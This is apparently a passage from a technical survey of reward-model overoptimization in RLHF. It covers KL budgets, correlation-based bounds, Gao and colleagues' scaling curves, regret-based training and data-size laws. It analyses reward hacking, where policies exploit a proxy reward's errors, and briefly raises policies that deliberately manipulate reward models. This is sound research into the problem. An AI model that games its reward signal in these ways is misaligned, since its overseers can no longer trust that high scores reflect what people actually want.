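Their small example shows how little the error needs to depend on the gold reward for there to be a best KL. The gold reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre responses (gold reward between −1 and 1), the proxy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. For all other responses, the proxy is exact. The error has thin tails and averages zero at every gold reward, so its covariance with the gold reward is zero. The table shows what happens when we keep only the responses with the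 highest proxy scores. The KL of this selection is −log of the share kept.

| Share of responses kept | K (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| 34% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| 14% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.34 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.32 |

The gold reward peaks at about 1.1 nats and then loses more than half of its gain, even without a penalty for computation. At first, selection favors excellent responses. But a gold reward of 4 is much rarer than a mediocre response with 4 points of luck, so mediocre responses outnumber excellent ones at high scores. The gold reward's limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck. The recovery takes tens of nats.

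Calibration would remove this peak. A response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 0.87, while one with a score of 4 has only 0.29. A developer who knew this would reverse the raw proxy's ranking and prefer the first response.

In this example the gold reward stays above its starting value. It would end up below that value if the large errors were on bad responses instead of mediocre ones. Independent error, however heavy-tailed, cannot cause such a fall when the policy favors responses purely by their proxy score, because the policy would still favor better responses on average. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a fall below the starting value in unpenalized RLHF, which suggests that the proxy's largest errors were on worse-than-typical responses.

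### What a correlation guarantees

The models so far assume a particular form of error, whereas the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes only that the proxy and true rewards are correlated under the reference policy. The correlation, ρ, is the average product of the two rewards over the reference policy's responses, after each reward is shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to have standard deviation 1. A response that the reference policy rarely produces barely affects ρ, so the proxy can be very wrong about it and still have a high correlation.

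The proof takes a few steps. Let e be the standardized proxy minus ρ times the standardized gold reward, which is the part of the proxy that the gold reward does not explain. Under the reference policy, e averages zero and has variance 1 − ρ². Under a new policy, its average can be at most

√(1 − ρ²) · √χ²,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product. That average is also exactly the standardized proxy gain minus ρ times the standardized gold gain. Rearranging gives the lower bound on the gold gain in the previous section. The penalty on distance in that bound shrinks slowly as the proxy improves: halving the penalty for a correlation of 0.9 requires a correlation of about 0.975.

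The proof also shows why χ² takes the place of KL. A correlation limits only the variance of e, and a very rare response can have an enormous error without adding much variance. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a response with a probability of one in a million. Its error e can be as large as 436 standard deviations. A policy that writes this response 1% of the time is only 0.08 nats from the reference policy, but the average error rises by 4.4 standard deviations. The χ² divergence of that policy is about 100, so a χ² penalty would register the danger. (Researchers have also built χ² penalties into direct preference methods.)

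Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy does not guarantee a larger gain, even though the bound also contains a factor of 1/ρ. The guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and that multiplier rises from 0.33 at a correlation of 0.6 to 0.63 at 0.9.

For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. Maximizing the guaranteed gain then leaves the developer at the reference policy, with a budget of zero. For every such correlation, they also construct a problem in which maximizing the guaranteed gain finds the best policy for the true reward. The correlation alone therefore does not determine how far it is best to move from the reference policy.

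They also define failure more strictly than overoptimization, counting a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward falls below the reference policy's. In the table above, the policy at 4 nats is well past the peak, but it is not reward hacking by this definition.

For tasks with many steps, the choice of which distributions the divergence compares also matters. RLHF usually compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, while the simulated patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. Applying the KL penalty to how often the policy reached each situation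 and action instead raised the reward to −48,900, and replacing KL with χ² then raised it only to −47,600.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because what happens also depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in such tasks, no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

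### Limiting the damage or repairing the proxy

All of these results take the proxy as it is. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to this in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". A small KL budget limits the harm that a flawed proxy's errors can do, but it doesn't correct them, and it also rules out good policies that are far from the reference policy.

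Their alternative changes the reward. For each prompt, they assume that the true scores could differ from the proxy scores by a total of up to δ, and they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between its reward and that of the best policy for the same true scores. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0. With δ = 1, the policy always gives the first response. With δ = 4, it gives the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, because the second might well be better. In training, the method adds a bonus to responses that score well but are still improbable.

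Wang and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a separate, larger reward model as the gold standard. None of the runs used an explicit KL penalty.

| Training method | Highest gold reward | K at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The last method guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret, and Wang and colleagues consider it too pessimistic. Changing the reward raised the peak but did not remove it, and gold reward could still fall under every method once the policy had moved too far. The regret method also peaked at a smaller K than GRPO, so a higher peak need not occur at a larger K.

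The experiment did not compare the regret method with a well-chosen KL penalty, so it does not show that the method is better than one. The method also needs information about the error. Wang and colleagues set the initial δ by scoring a pilot set of responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and they tuned the other settings with the stronger model as the judge. A developer without a better judge could not do either.

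If developers know how a proxy goes wrong, they should correct it, as the calibration argument implies. The main argument for keeping a hedge is that developers who don't know this can at least stay close to a policy whose behavior they know. As the KL penalty grows, the policy approaches the reference policy, which already writes sensible text. The regret method's ideal policy instead approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses as δ grows, which for a language model would mostly produce gibberish.

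Wang and colleagues themselves use KL as a warning sign. Their method increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and they justify this with an inequality that holds for every positive number s:

average error under the policy ≤ (1/s) · [ K + log(average of e^(s · error) under the reference policy) ].

Here the error is the absolute difference between the proxy and gold rewards. The last term depends only on the reference policy, so K is the only part of the bound that changes during training. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues. If the tails are thin, capping K limits the damage.

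The same inequality holds for signed errors. If these average zero under the reference policy and have Gaussian tails with standard deviation v, the average overestimate is at most v√(2K). A Gaussian proxy with standard deviation σ gains σ√(2K), so the gold gain is at least

(σ − v) · √(2K).

When v is smaller than σ, this guarantee keeps growing with K, so a developer who knows v has no reason to stop. When v is larger than σ, the formula gives the most that the gold reward can fall. With σ = 1 and v = 1.5, it can fall by at most 1 point at 2 nats and 2 points at 8 nats. With v = 0.5, the guaranteed gains are 1 and 2 points. If a developer who doesn't know which case applies stops at 2 nats rather than 8, they give up 1 point of guaranteed gain in one case and avoid 1 point of possible loss in the other. The KL limit makes sense if they think the loss is more likely, or if they would mind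 it more than missing an equal gain.

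## The first systematic curves: reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Theory does not settle whether real reward models make errors that cause the gold reward to fall. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2022.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written answers. To create 100,000 synthetic comparisons, they had a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompt and labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with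 PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect, and the gold scores included no deduction for computation. So if the gold reward fell, the responses had become worse by the gold model's standard.

One large batch of responses per prompt is enough to estimate the whole best-of-n curve. OpenAI's article on Goodhart's law describes an estimator that weights each response's gold score by the fraction of all n-response subsets in which that response has the highest proxy reward. For example, a batch of four contains six pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward ranks first in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none. The best-of-2 estimate is therefore the sum of their gold scores weighted by 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

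One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a proxy with 12 million parameters selected as n grew.

| n | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
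| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy's top-scoring answer was the right one at n = 10, but at larger n other answers scored higher. The gold model is also flawed, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Single prompts give ragged curves like this one, and the smooth hump appears only in averages over many prompts.

### Two formulas

For the average gold reward R, measured from the reference policy, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

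best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of K, α sets the gain, and β sets the loss. Each method has its own α and β.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the data they used to choose them is weak evidence. They tested the best-of-n formula better, on data they collected after choosing it. They chose it with data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the rest of the curve well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they had already seen results at large KL distances when they chose the formula, so they could only refit it to the early part of each curve and check how well it extended to the rest.

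The reinforcement-learning formula is also wrong near the starting point, where its slope with respect to d is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curves extrapolated much worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curves were nearly the same as the logarithmic ones. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances. The logarithmic formula has since proved useful elsewhere, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to direct preference methods.

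With β = 0 and α = ρσ√2, both formulas reduce to the Gaussian example, a straight line in d that never turns down. When β is above zero, the best-of-n formula has the same form as Mroueh's ceiling, with β replacing the overestimation δ. Either a penalty on computation or errors in the proxy could therefore explain its shape, but computation was not penalized here, so β must come from errors in the proxy.

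### Where the peak falls

The peak is where the slope of R with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β) and K* = (α/2β)².

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so

K* = exp(2α/β − 2).

The gold gain at the peak is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β · exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n score as α/2β, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

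The table applies these formulas to invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout.

| Method | β | K* (nats) | Gold gain at the peak | K at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 25 | 2.50 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

Halving β for best-of-n quadruples K* and doubles the gain at the peak. For example, if K* rises from 6.25 to 25 nats, reaching the peak takes about 200 billion samples per prompt instead of about 1,400, which nobody could do in practice. With a good enough proxy, a developer would run out of compute for sampling long before the gold reward began to fall.

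In reinforcement learning, K* depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in β moves the estimated peak a long way. If β is 0.36 instead of 0.4, the peak is at 35 nats instead of 20. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 20 nats when the true peak is at 35 still gives 97% of the available gain. More generally, stopping at half of K* gives 95% of the peak gain under the reinforcement-learning formula and 91% under the best-of-n formula, while stopping at twice K* gives 92% and 83%. Because overshooting loses more of the gain than undershooting by the same factor, a developer who is unsure where the peak is should aim somewhat below the best guess.

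### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model but kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Under both methods, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β fell as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning a single α worked for every size, so α/β rose as β fell, and K* must therefore rise with size. In best-of-n α changed too, but the published curves also show K* rising. Lambert reads the curves as peaking later and declining more gently for larger proxies, and as falling especially hard for small reward models under reinforcement learning.

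This is strong evidence for the proxy-reliability rationale. The comparison gave computation no weight, and only the proxy changed. If saving computation were the only reason to stop, there would have been no peak under those conditions, but there was one, and it moved to a higher KL as the proxy improved. Counting computation would instead favor stopping earlier with a larger reward model, because each score takes more computation.

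In the reinforcement-learning fits, the larger reward models were better mainly because they lost less as optimization continued. The position of the peak alone does not show this, but the constant α does. Every reward model gains the same amount, α, by 1 nat, where log d is zero, so the models differ in how much they lose later. (One nat is close to the region where the formula breaks down, so the exact equality there is weak evidence.) In the Gaussian example, by contrast, a worse proxy only reduces the gain from each nat.

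Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, in which optimization selects for noise. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy breaks down on unfamiliar responses. When a reader of their online summary doubted that these effects separate so neatly, they defended the separation for simple independent noise but agreed that it is blurry in other cases.

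The synthetic gold model probably exaggerates the effect of proxy size. The proxy and gold models shared an architecture, and a 3-billion-parameter proxy probably shares more of the 6-billion-parameter gold model's mistakes than a 3-million-parameter proxy does. The gold score cannot reveal shared mistakes. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues write that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the fall in β may therefore come from the proxy growing more like the gold model without becoming more reliable by human standards. The setup also leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues suspect is most of the difficulty.

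*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later found gains from size with a different kind of reward model. It trained policies to write stories, using as the reward a language model that reads two stories and writes down which is better. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the study compared judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the policy's highest gold Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise contests, rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Among judges that reasoned first, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion. The best ratings mostly came in the last tenth of training, so these runs show that larger judges raise the gold reward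 but give little evidence of where it would have peaked.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization under both methods. This result is less open to the objection about shared architecture, because the proxy's size stayed the same. It agrees with the results on reward-model size, but α and β did not change cleanly with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues address that gap in their 2026 law.

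Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them hardly improved the gold reward. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, which surprised Gao and colleagues and contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They suggest it may be an artifact of this setup.

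They checked whether reward models trained on small datasets did poorly only because they had taken too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, gave 0.655. The repeated passes did not change the gold reward at all, so the reward model had lacked information about preferences, which more training on the same comparisons could not supply.

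### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy would exploit the flaws in a reward model sooner, which would put the peak at a smaller K. They optimized both policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy also had a lower K after the same number of training steps.

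This is roughly what we would expect if K* marks the distance at which a given proxy stops being reliable, since the proxy was the same. A limit based on computation should have moved, because the larger policy has five times as many parameters and needs more computation per token. A developer may well prefer to stop earlier with the larger policy because of the cost of that computation, but the peak in gold reward is not a reason to do so.

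Results from two policies are weak evidence for a general rule, and later work supports only part of it. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also reports that larger policies gain less. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues raise more doubt about whether the peak stays in the same place across policy sizes. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold rating near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450, so the early peak depends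 on the judge as well as the policy. These peaks are also measured in training steps, and a policy whose KL grows faster per step would peak earlier even if K* were the same. The experiments therefore don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, but they show that a developer can't reuse a step count from a small policy on a large one.

Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

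### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the one experiment with a KL penalty, the policy and the reward model both had 1.2 billion parameters, and only λ varied. A higher λ made a run settle at a smaller K, but at any given K the gold reward was the same as in a run without a penalty. A developer could therefore have reached the same K and gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

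The proxy reward did depend on λ, and runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at the same K. This agrees with theory, because the penalized objective favors the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL. But the gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all overestimation. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments for this reason.

Lambert's textbook instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. The 2022 curves do not support this, since the penalty left the gold reward at a given KL unchanged and widened the gap between proxy and gold.

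In the 2022 experiment, early stopping and a KL penalty were equally good for the gold reward at a given K. This does not mean that the penalty doesn't help, since stopping at a KL threshold is, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes, an implicit form of KL regularization. Either method will do if the aim is to guard against an unreliable proxy, but early stopping is better for saving computation, because the penalized runs needed more steps to reach the same K.

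This reading also reconciles two later results that seem to conflict. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy reward but improved the policy's win rate. Raychev and colleagues got better results from a weaker penalty in online DPO, a direct preference method that keeps collecting fresh comparisons. As they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the K recorded at that peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89 nats. If λ mainly decides where on the curve a run ends, a stronger penalty helps runs that would otherwise go past the peak and hurts runs that have not reached it. Neither sweep shows that the penalty changes the gold reward at a fixed K.

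Gao and colleagues are less sure of this result than of their others because they had seen signs that it depends on the training settings. PPO also discourages large changes between updates, which slows the growth of K even when λ is zero. Gao and colleagues do not know why this effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. In the online discussion, they guessed that the many extra steps of a penalized run might make the policy exploit the proxy somewhat more.

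A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the equivalence can't hold for every proxy. If the proxy were as good as the gold model, a penalized run's extra proxy reward would also be extra gold reward, so the penalty would beat early stopping. The 2022 result therefore applies to reward models well short of the gold model. Nobody in that study trained a policy on the gold model itself, which would have shown whether the penalty then beats early stopping and whether the hump disappears.

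Other ways of controlling the distance have worked better than a fixed penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. With an ordinary reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, this method gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically makes the current policy the new reference policy. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by a further factor of e^(r/λ), so after i rounds the ideal policy is the original reference policy tilted by e^(ir/λ). Keeping the original reference and lowering the KL coefficient to λ/i in round i gives the same ideal policy. In the experiment, lowering the coefficient did better than keeping it fixed, but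 resetting the reference did better still. Since the ideal policies are identical, the difference must come from the path that training takes. The paper attributes it to each reset holding the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate. This explanation relies on the proxy being reliable within a region, but that region moves with training and need not be centered on the starting model.

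### A nat in best-of-n is not a nat in reinforcement learning

In the 2022 study, best-of-n and reinforcement learning started from the same policy and optimized the same proxies, but reinforcement learning used far more KL, about ten times as much according to Lambert. The gold reward took more nats both to rise and to fall under reinforcement learning. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n. But in reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

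Members of the same group had made this point a few months earlier in OpenAI's article, writing that "not all nats are equal." Their example was WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 64 answers, which has a KL of at most 3.2 nats, worked better than reinforcement learning, although best-of-64 also browsed many more websites. In a worked example, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible at each KL, which leaves little room for another method to achieve a higher win rate at the same KL.

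This is a problem for both rationales. If K measured computation, the method that used more nats would also use more computation. But OpenAI describes best-of-n as the more information-efficient method, even though it takes more computation at large KL, where it has to draw tens of thousands of responses per prompt.

In reinforcement learning, K grows with the square of the number of steps, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to d. A fixed penalty on each training step for the resources it uses therefore grows in proportion to d, whereas the KL penalty grows with d². In the Gaussian example, the reward gain is also proportional to d. If the first step's gain outweighs its penalty there, so does every later step's, and the per-step penalty gives no finite best K. A finite best K would need rewards that level off faster than in the Gaussian case, or a per-step penalty that rises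 with distance.

The proxy-reliability rationale has a different problem. The gold reward peaked at very different values of K under the two methods, but it should peak at about the same K if a reward model is simply trustworthy up to some number of nats. Part of the KL in reinforcement learning presumably comes from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so the policy can be many nats from its starting point without having moved far in the directions where the proxy fails.

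Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the early gold-reward gains of best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak. A developer who applied a KL budget from a best-of-n experiment to reinforcement learning would therefore stop much too early and miss that peak.

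## How more and fresher preference data change the budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues address the question with a theorem and a larger experiment. In their law, the gold gain grows like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Two ceilings on the gold reward

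The theorem describes a simplified world with a large pool of possible responses. Their gold rewards are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The dataset holds M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without any information about rewards, so it earns the mean reward on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way at all, but its gain over the reference policy is at most

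σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one ceiling from K and the other from M. The first is the Gaussian limit given earlier. It follows from the inequality that Wang and colleagues used to bound a proxy's error, with the error replaced by the excess reward (the gold reward minus its mean). The gain is at most K/s + sσ²/2 for every positive s, and this bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives σ√(2K).

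For the second ceiling, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. Choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average, so the policy can't do better than always picking the best suitable response among those compared. The average of e^(s · excess reward) for that best response is at most the sum of the averages for all the candidates, which is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(s²σ²/2). Taking logarithms limits the gain to log(1 + 2pM)/s + sσ²/2. This is the first ceiling's bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of s completes the proof.

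If p is 0.01, the second ceiling becomes the tighter limit at 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons, where the gain is at most 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, this happens at 7.6 nats, where the gain is at most 3.9σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 (log 10) more nats.

Aouad and colleagues also show how much of the ceiling a policy can reach. Their construction uses all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. About p√(2M) of those responses suit the prompt, so the achievable gain follows √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both quantities are large. This logarithm grows half as fast with M as the one in the ceiling, by 1.15 nats for tenfold more data. The paper describes the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, but that requires a very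 large M. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 in the ceiling and 1.5 in the achievable gain.

The same ceiling holds with noisy labels, but guaranteeing that it is reached takes far more data. If the label noise is on the same scale as the spread of rewards, the proof's allowance for ranking mistakes at 300,000 comparisons is about 30,000 standard deviations of reward. With an allowance that large, the proof falls back on a policy that uses a single comparison.

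### What the rule assumes

A developer can use the rule to work out how the budget should change, but not what it should be, because the result depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats for p = 1 and 8.7 nats for p = 0.01.

The theorem also depends on a convenient reference policy, one that chooses only among the suitable responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has a million suitable responses, a thousand of which appear in the comparisons. Moving to a policy that always gives the best of that thousand takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence if the reference policy is spread evenly over the thousand, but 13.8 nats if it is spread evenly over the million. A language model answering a new prompt is more like the second case, so a budget of log(pM) could be too small even if the theorem's other assumptions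 hold.

Under the theorem, the gold reward levels off as the KL budget grows. The proxy in the proof is calibrated, so optimizing it cannot lower the gold reward on average. Once the policy always picks the response with the highest expected reward, any remaining budget goes unused. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget that grows faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but the theorem includes no mechanism that would cause it.

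We can't use the law to distinguish between the two reasons for limiting KL, because a penalty per nat would also make the best K rise as more data improved the proxy. If gold reward fell later with more data, that would be evidence for the proxy-reliability rationale.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as the gold standard. They took 1,000 user prompts from LMArena, a public chatbot-comparison site, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They split these into 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. They first labeled the response with the higher gold reward as the winner in every pair. They also made a second version with labels sampled using the Bradley–Terry formula, and a third of those labels differed from the first version.

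The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They also applied exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by e^(r/λ) to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n or λ. They then tested which function of M best fit these peaks, with a free intercept and slope for each function.

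The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
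| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, √log M also fitted well for the 1.7B proxy (0.989 under both methods) and for the 4B proxy under best-of-n (0.972).

The experiment leaves little doubt that returns to data diminish sharply, since M and √M fit far worse than log M and √log M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the 0.6B proxy the two were statistically indistinguishable, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, paired tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies. The two functions are hard to tell apart because, over this range, curves with the same endpoints never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

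The good fit is not due to Gaussian rewards. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards for four of the test prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed toward low scores, so exceptionally good responses were rarer than the theorem assumes.

Larger datasets also meant more prompts and more training steps. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons and each proxy trained on its data once, so the smallest run took one step and the largest 500. Adding more comparisons for the same few prompts might help much less.

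### The height of the peak is not its location

Aouad and colleagues fitted their law to the height of the peak in gold reward. They fitted no law to the n or K at which that peak occurred, which is what the advice about K concerns.

More preference data can raise the peak gold reward without changing the best KL budget. In the earlier Gaussian example, best-of-8,192 gains about 3.8ρσ, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward. If more data raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.7, the highest gain in the experiment would grow from 1.9σ to 2.7σ, but the best n would stay at 8,192. This 40% rise equals the rise in √log M between the smallest and largest datasets, so the peak heights alone can't show whether the best budget grows with the data.

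The range of n also limits what the experiment could show about large datasets. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to 8.0 nats, but the ceiling at 300,000 comparisons is 8.7 nats for p = 0.01 and 13.3 nats for p = 1. Testing the 13.3-nat ceiling would take about 1.6 million responses per prompt.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Reinforcement learning uses several times as many nats as best-of-n for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 nats for tenfold more data shouldn't be applied to it.

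### Why fresh comparisons differ from more comparisons

All of these comparisons came from the reference policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even unlimited data from that policy can leave the proxy inaccurate on the responses the policy gives later in training. If the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences on every response, training finds the best fit for the reference policy's responses. Once the policy has moved, a different fit would work better.

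The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version, in which the company trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. The results looked better, but the new model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle weekly. Meta kept its original 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the data throughout.

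In 2022 Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict what retraining should achieve. Suppose that a developer divides a distance d into k rounds of d/k each and renews the reward model before every round. If α and β stay the same, each round gains (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain over a single round is β · d · log k. Renewal helps most when β is large, meaning the proxy degrades most with distance. It leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not reduce ordinary noise in the scores.

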